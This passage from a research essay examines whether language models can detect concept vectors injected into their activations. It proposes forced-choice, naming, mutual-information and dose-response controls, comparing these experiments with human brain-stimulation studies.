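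This is the strongest evidence against a simple yes-shift. It is weaker evidence against the idea that injection lowers the model's confidence, because a meaningful vector and its opposite could both do that, even though noise of equal size doesn't.

The researchers then looked for the parts of Gemma that produce the answer. Removing the injection response of the 200 patterns that most strongly promote "Yes" hardly changed detection, and copying that response into trials without an injection produced almost no reports. The patterns behind Gemma's default "no", which an injection weakens, had a much larger effect. When the researchers returned these to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the weakened activity into trials with no injection, Gemma falsely reported one up to 25.1% of the time.

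An injection therefore seems to work mainly by weakening Gemma's default "no" rather than by adding a "yes". Macar and colleagues regard this as a mechanism for detecting anomalies, and it does respond to disturbances in many directions. But an injection that weakened every "no" would also work this way. It could leave Gemma's answer about Australia and Asia unchanged because the model knows the geography. It could still change the answer about injected thoughts, because that answer depended on little besides the default.

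Researchers could check for a general effect on "no" by recording the same patterns while Gemma answers unrelated questions during an injection. If the patterns weakened only when the question was about injected thoughts, a general effect would be an unlikely explanation. If they weakened equally for every question, Gemma's "yes" would still depend on the injection, but it would be much less clear that the model was answering the question about its own state.

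## Controls that do not rest on a yes-or-no answer

An intervention that pushes a subject towards "yes" can mislead researchers only if they ask a yes-or-no question. Researchers can instead ask when or where the intervention happened, or what it contained. They can also check whether reports recur and increase with the dose, and whether their test would show that subjects can detect the intervention if they can.

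### Two intervals, one intervention

In a two-interval forced-choice test, the researcher marks two short intervals, intervenes in one at random and asks the subject which one it was. The subject can't answer "neither". A subject who detects nothing will be right 50% of the time, however keen or reluctant they are to report an effect.

In signal detection theory, each interval gives the subject some amount of evidence, and the subject picks the interval with more. The difference between the two amounts averages d′, and its standard deviation is √2, because both intervals contribute noise. The share of correct answers is therefore

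P(correct) = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the reverse of z and turns a point on the bell curve back into a share. The criterion doesn't appear in the formula, because a greater readiness to say yes applies to both intervals and cancels out. A subject may still prefer to answer "the second one", but if the order is random, this preference can't lift the score above 50%.

| d′ | Correct choices between two intervals | Hit rate on a yes-or-no question, with 1% false positives |
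|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 3% |
| 1 | 76% | 9% |
| 2 | 92% | 37% |

A cautious patient with a sensitivity (d′) of 1 could deny feeling nine pulses out of ten, yet still be right about three times out of four when asked which of two intervals contained the pulse.

The formula also gives a test of the results from Claude. If Opus 4.1's measured d′ of about 1.8 reflects detection, the model should pick the correct interval out of two about 90% of the time. If injections only push it towards answering "yes", it should score about 50%, provided the injection stops before the question.

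### Patients who had to choose

In *Perceiving electrical stimulation of identified human visual areas*, Murphey, Maunsell and colleagues (2009) used brain scans to identify the visual area under each of their patients' electrodes. Patients almost always detected stimulation of the early visual areas, where the cortex begins to process what the eyes see, but rarely detected stimulation of later areas, such as the fusiform face area, which responds strongly to faces.

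At sites where patients perceived something, the researchers varied the current during a forced-choice task to find the weakest current patients could detect. These thresholds were similar in early and late areas, and patients' readiness to say yes can't explain the similarity. But the researchers used forced choice only at sites where patients had already perceived something, so the claim that patients rarely detect stimulation in late areas still depends on what patients chose to report.

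In *Electrocorticography links human temporoparietal junction to visual perception*, Beauchamp, Sun and colleagues (2012) used forced choice at a site where patients had reported nothing. They first asked three patients what they saw when current passed through an electrode. Sixteen electrodes produced a phosphene, a brief spot of light, and 128 did not.

The researchers then stimulated phosphene sites at different currents, and patients had to say which of two intervals contained the current. Their choices were close to chance at the lowest currents and nearly perfect at the highest. At currents near the threshold, the paper's statistics imply about 375 correct choices and 94 wrong ones, or 80% correct. If patients guessed whenever they didn't see a phosphene, they saw one on about 60% of these trials and guessed correctly on another 20%.

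The researchers recorded fast electrical activity at the temporoparietal junction, a region on the side of the brain, towards the back. This activity rose by 99% when patients chose correctly and by 42% when they chose wrongly, although the current was the same. Even on the wrong trials, it rose more in the interval with current than in the one without (p = 0.03). The pulse apparently had a faint effect on the patients' brains even when it didn't help them answer.

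When the researchers stimulated the temporoparietal junction, patients chose the correct interval 49% of the time. This is better evidence that they felt nothing than a "no" would be, and their near-perfect scores at other sites show that they understood the task. But the 95% interval for their accuracy runs from 32% to 65%, which is consistent with a d′ of up to about 0.5.

When patients had to locate a very faint striped pattern on a screen, they were right 58% of the time without stimulation. With stimulation, they were right 76% of the time if the pattern was on the same side as the electrode, and 53% if it was on the opposite side. The current may therefore have shifted patients' attention even though they couldn't detect it, but the improvement from 58% to 76% was only just significant (p = 0.05).

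Forced choice is slow because it takes about 200 trials, each with two intervals, to have an 80% chance of telling a true score of 60% from guessing. In *Playing the electric light orchestra*, a review of electrical stimulation of the visual cortex, Cicmil and Krug (2015) note that clinical demands limit the time available with patients, which often rules out fully controlled experiments on several people.

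### Which sentence held the injection?

Hahami and colleagues gave two forced-choice tasks to Llama-3.1-8B, whose apparent detection on yes-or-no questions came entirely from a general push towards "YES".

In one task, the model read ten numbered sentences. The researchers injected a concept vector while it processed one of them, then asked which sentence had the injected thought. They repeated this with the injection at each of the ten positions, so neither the sentences' content nor a bias toward a particular number could raise the score above chance. In the other task, they injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths, asked which injection was stronger, then swapped the strengths and asked again.

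| Task | Chance | Best score | Where the best score occurred | Later layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the injected sentence among ten | 10% | 88% | Layer 2, strength 5 | Chance beyond layer 8 |
| Find the stronger of two injections | 50% | 83% | Layer 3, strengths 3 and 7 | 47% on average in layers 15–30 |

A push towards "YES" can't help a model choose between "3" and "7". The meaning of the concept vector can't help either, because it is the same wherever the researchers inject it. Llama must have used information about the location of the injection, which the yes-or-no question had not revealed.

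The scores are not quite comparable. In the ten-sentence task, the researchers took the number the model rated most likely. In the strength task, they first subtracted the model's bias toward "1" or "2" when nothing was injected, so 83% is not the share of answers the model would have got right.

The model may also have chosen the injected sentence because it stood out, without detecting the change to its activations. Researchers could test this by asking an unrelated question after the same injection, such as which sentence is the shortest. If the model still favoured the injected sentence, it would have a general bias towards disturbed text, similar to the yes-shift. Even if it did not, the result would apply only to injections in the earliest layers. Opus 4.1 did best with injections about two thirds of the way through its layers, where Llama's accuracy was at chance.

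### Naming the right thing

Suggestion can get a subject to say "yes", but it rarely supplies the right content. Lindsey's prompt didn't contain the injected word, so it couldn't tell the model which of 50 concepts to name. If researchers inject each concept equally often, and the names a model gives have nothing to do with the injections, the expected share of correct names is

(1/50) × (q₁ + q₂ + … + q₅₀)

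where each q is the share of trials on which the model names that concept. These shares can't add up to more than 1, so the chance level can't exceed 2%, even for a model with a favourite word. A model that always answers "apple" scores 2% if apple is one of the 50 concepts and zero if it isn't.

A favourite word distorts the results more when researchers look at concepts one at a time, because the same model would appear to recognise every injection of "apple". The chance rate would also exceed 2% if the researchers used fewer concepts or injected the model's favourites more often.

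Opus 4.1 named the right concept on about 10 of 50 trials. At a chance level of 2%, ten or more correct names would occur about once in 20 million experiments, so neither the prompt nor lucky guessing plausibly explains the result. The remaining problem is that the concept vector itself pushes the model towards the right word.

A patient's description can serve a similar purpose if researchers can check it against something the patient doesn't know. Cicmil and Krug report that patients see phosphenes in the part of the visual field that the stimulated patch of cortex represents. They also describe a patient who reported a "blue, purple colour" when researchers stimulated an area involved in colour vision. Later recordings from the same electrode showed the strongest response to blue-purple. A patient would be unlikely to guess that, but the probability of a correct guess is hard to estimate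 without a fixed list of answers.

Patients sometimes don't give the description researchers expect. Murphey and colleagues' patients never reported seeing a face, even when current reached the fusiform face area. When stimulating that area made them see anything, it was a simple shape or colour. If the researchers' expectations had shaped the reports, some patients might have reported faces. Patients in some earlier studies did report faces, but Cicmil and Krug point out that those studies generally used a lower stimulation frequency.

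### How much is a bit?

*Latent Introspection* combines naming with forced choice. After injecting one of nine concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the researchers showed the model a numbered list of all nine and recorded the probability it assigned to each number. They shuffled the list five times, so a preference for a number or a place in the list couldn't produce a good score.

They measured the result as mutual information, which is how much the model's choice reduces uncertainty about which concept they injected. One bit halves the number of equally likely candidates. Identifying one of nine concepts perfectly takes log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, and a choice unrelated to the injection provides zero bits.

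| Prompt | Mutual information | Share of maximum | Candidates left, out of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 0.61 bits | 19% | 5.9 |
| Document arguing that AI introspection is possible | 1.05 bits | 33% | 4.3 |
| Best of 24 prompts | 1.66 bits | 52% | 2.8 |

The last column expresses the remaining uncertainty as a number of equally likely concepts. The model's choice narrowed nine candidates to the equivalent of about four with the document and six without it. If errors were spread evenly over the other eight concepts, this would mean the document raised accuracy from about 48% to 61%, where guessing gives 11%.

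Without the document, the model gave "yes" a probability of only 0.3% after an injection, but more than half of the information about the concept was already there. The document raised the probability of "yes" more than a hundredfold and the information about the concept by about 70%. It seems to have done more to make the model report an injection than to help it identify the injected concept.

Mutual information rewards consistent errors. If a model always chose "music" after an injection of "cats", and at no other time, it would get full credit for those trials without ever naming the injected concept. The average also hides large differences between concepts. With the best prompt, the model identified programming 99.9% of the time and death 89% of the time, but never identified cats or bread.

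The model failed to name cats, even though it began to discuss them unprompted when the researchers injected the "cat" vector while it was writing. This suggests that naming a concept takes more than making the right word more likely. However, the researchers had removed the vector before asking, and its effect may have faded more for some concepts than for others.

The nine-way choice rules out random disturbance and a general shift toward answering yes as explanations for the correct choices. It doesn't show that the model detected the injection, because "no injection" was not one of the possible answers, and a concept can stand out without seeming injected.

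### Repetition and dose

Researchers can also keep the same question and be stricter about which answers they accept. Parvizi and colleagues, for example, required effects to recur, grow stronger as the current increased and be absent on sham trials.

Repetition quickly screens out false reports if they occur independently of one another. The table uses Fox and Parvizi's false-positive rate of 6.9% and two hypothetical real effects, one that a patient feels on 60% of pulses and one on 90%.

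| Rule for accepting an effect | False report accepted | Real effect accepted, felt 60% of the time | Real effect accepted, felt 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One yes from one pulse | 6.9% | 60% | 90% |
| Two from two | 0.5% | 36% | 81% |
| Three from three | 0.03% | 22% | 73% |
| At least two from three | 1.4% | 65% | 97% |

Requiring every pulse to produce the effect rules out most of the less dependable effects. Beauchamp and colleagues' patients, for example, seem to have seen a phosphene on only about 60% of trials with near-threshold current. If a patient gives false reports on 6.9% of shams, requiring one sham per site will also disqualify about 7% of real effects.

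False reports may persist on repetition more often than the table suggests, because a patient who has just described a tingle may expect another. Returning to the site later, after testing other sites, would make the repeated report more independent of the first.

Requiring effects to grow with the current causes a different problem, because more current can change an effect instead of strengthening it. Cicmil and Krug report that strong stimulation of the primary visual cortex sometimes adds a second phosphene, mirrored across the horizontal midline, perhaps because the current has reached neighbouring tissue. An evoked memory or emotion may vary even more, since it could depend on what the patient was thinking about when the pulse arrived.

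The strict filter suits a surgeon who needs a map of dependable effects, but it is a poor way to estimate how often stimulation changes experience, especially in regions where effects are faint or variable. For those regions, researchers could report how often each site produced the effect instead of accepting or rejecting the site. Six reports from ten real pulses and none from ten shams would be fairly strong evidence of an effect (p ≈ 0.01), even though four real pulses produced no report. At 10 to 20 seconds per trial, the 20 trials would take three to seven minutes, which is feasible for a few puzzling sites but not for hundreds.

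Forced choice makes the dose requirement much harder to satisfy by suggestion. A patient can describe each successive pulse as stronger without feeling any of them, but can't choose more accurately as the current rises unless they detect something.

### A model trained to detect injections

If a model reports no injections, it may be unable to detect them, or the test may be missing an ability the model has. A positive control helps separate these possibilities by running the test on a subject that should pass. Beauchamp and colleagues used high-current trials as this control. Researchers studying language models can train a model to pass the test.

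Fonseca Rivera (2025), in *Training Introspective Behavior*, trained DeepSeek-7B, a small open-weight model, on injections of 40 concepts. Each injection affected only the last token of the prompt, so the model had to carry the information into its answer. Half the training examples had no injection, and the correct answer to those was "I do not detect any injected thoughts." The training used five wordings of the question and four injection strengths to discourage the model from learning only one phrase or one size of disturbance.

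| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Claims of an injection, with one | 3 of 240 (1.2%) | 95% |
| Claims of an injection, without one | 4 of 60 (6.7%) | 0 of 60 |
| Concept detected and correctly named | 1 of 240 (0.4%) | 85% on new concepts at the lowest strength |

The 85% is 17 correct answers on 20 concepts that weren't in the training data, with a 95% interval from 64% to 95%. The zero false positives are compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, at least for the few prompts Fonseca Rivera used.

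At the highest injection strength, the model still reported an injection on 95% of trials but named the right concept on only 55%, partly because it got stuck repeating "I detect". Its naming accuracy was far above chance, but a rule that accepted only effects that grow with strength would have rejected it.

The experiment shows that a small model can carry information from a brief injection into a correct report, and that a simple test can detect this. It doesn't show that DeepSeek-7B had a hidden ability before the training, which may have created it. Fonseca Rivera also acknowledges that the model may only match patterns in its activations, without awareness of its own state.

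Cicmil and Krug conclude that monkeys can detect stimulation of the primary visual cortex without special training, but seem to need training to detect it in later visual areas. If the same is true of people, a patient who notices nothing when a later visual area is stimulated might learn to notice something with training.

### Eight models and a sham

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, used a trained detector to check a much larger test. The study covered eight open-weight models with between 0.5 and 15 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. While a model processed an ordinary test question, on arithmetic or general knowledge for example, the software zeroed its activations, rescaled them, added noise to them or replaced them. The software then asked the model whether its computation had changed and how confident it was. The sham used the same test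 and follow-up questions but left the activations alone.

None of the eight models clearly distinguished the intervention from the sham. In the largest set of trials, with 11,216 matched pairs, d′ was 0.004. Someone using the answers to pick the altered trial from each pair would be right 50.07% of the time (the AUROC). The data rule out an advantage over guessing of more than about 0.15 percentage points.

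For the positive control, Ferrara trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B on 400 random directions and tested it on 100 new ones. The model reported all 100 interventions and gave no false positives on 100 shams, for a d′ of 5.15, the highest value that 100 trials of each kind can produce after the usual correction for perfect scores. This result shows that the test can register a very clear signal, but not that it would catch a faint one. A model that had learned to detect interventions only slightly better than chance would be a more demanding check.

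The information was also available in the untrained models. A linear probe, a simple classifier that Ferrara trained on a model's activations, identified interventions with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0% in Mistral-7B, compared with 50% for guessing. By layer 20, the probes made no errors on the test examples. The models' answers didn't reflect this information, just as the answers of patients who chose the wrong interval didn't reflect their brain activity.

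Ferrara's conclusion that the results show "current open-weight models" cannot introspect on this kind of event is too broad. All 11,216 pairs come from two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The other six each had between 10 and 88 usable pairs in the main comparison, based on at most 24 test questions, so the very narrow bound doesn't apply to them.

In the smaller set of trials that covered all eight models, Qwen2.5-7B answered "no change" on every usable trial, with or without an intervention. But its average stated confidence was 0.62 after an intervention and 0.86 after a sham. Picking the less confident answer from each pair of intervention and sham trials would identify the intervention about 65% of the time. Mistral-7B reported a change on 95% of interventions and 90% of shams. When a model nearly always gives the same answer, a forced choice between the two trials is more likely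 than a yes-or-no question to reveal whether it can tell them apart.

In a separate set of trials, Ferrara asked three of the models where the change had occurred but allowed them to decline. They declined on 967 of 1,184 intervention trials and gave a layer number on only 88. Hahami and colleagues avoided such refusals by reading the probabilities of the possible answers directly.

Another result complicates the claim that the models noticed nothing. GLM-4-9B reported a change on 38% of trials with a random perturbation, compared with 6.7% of targeted interventions and 4.5% of shams. The d′ for random perturbations against shams is about 1.4. Ferrara interprets such reports as a response to disturbance in general. They could reflect crude detection or a shift toward answering yes.

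Several differences could explain why Gemma3-27B and the larger Qwen models reported injections when Ferrara's eight models did not. Most of Ferrara's interventions damaged or replaced activations without adding a recognisable concept for the models to notice. Ferrara's models were also smaller, and the main trials intervened at layer 16, where Llama-3.1-8B also failed at Hahami and colleagues' tasks. Finally, Ferrara's models always gave their most likely answer, which hides any change too small to turn a "no" into a "yes".

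These differences all occurred together, so the results don't show which one mattered. A good first step would be to run Gemma3-27B through Ferrara's test, once with concept vectors and once with the original interventions. Gemma reports some concept injections without special training, so it could also provide the less extreme positive control that the study lacked.
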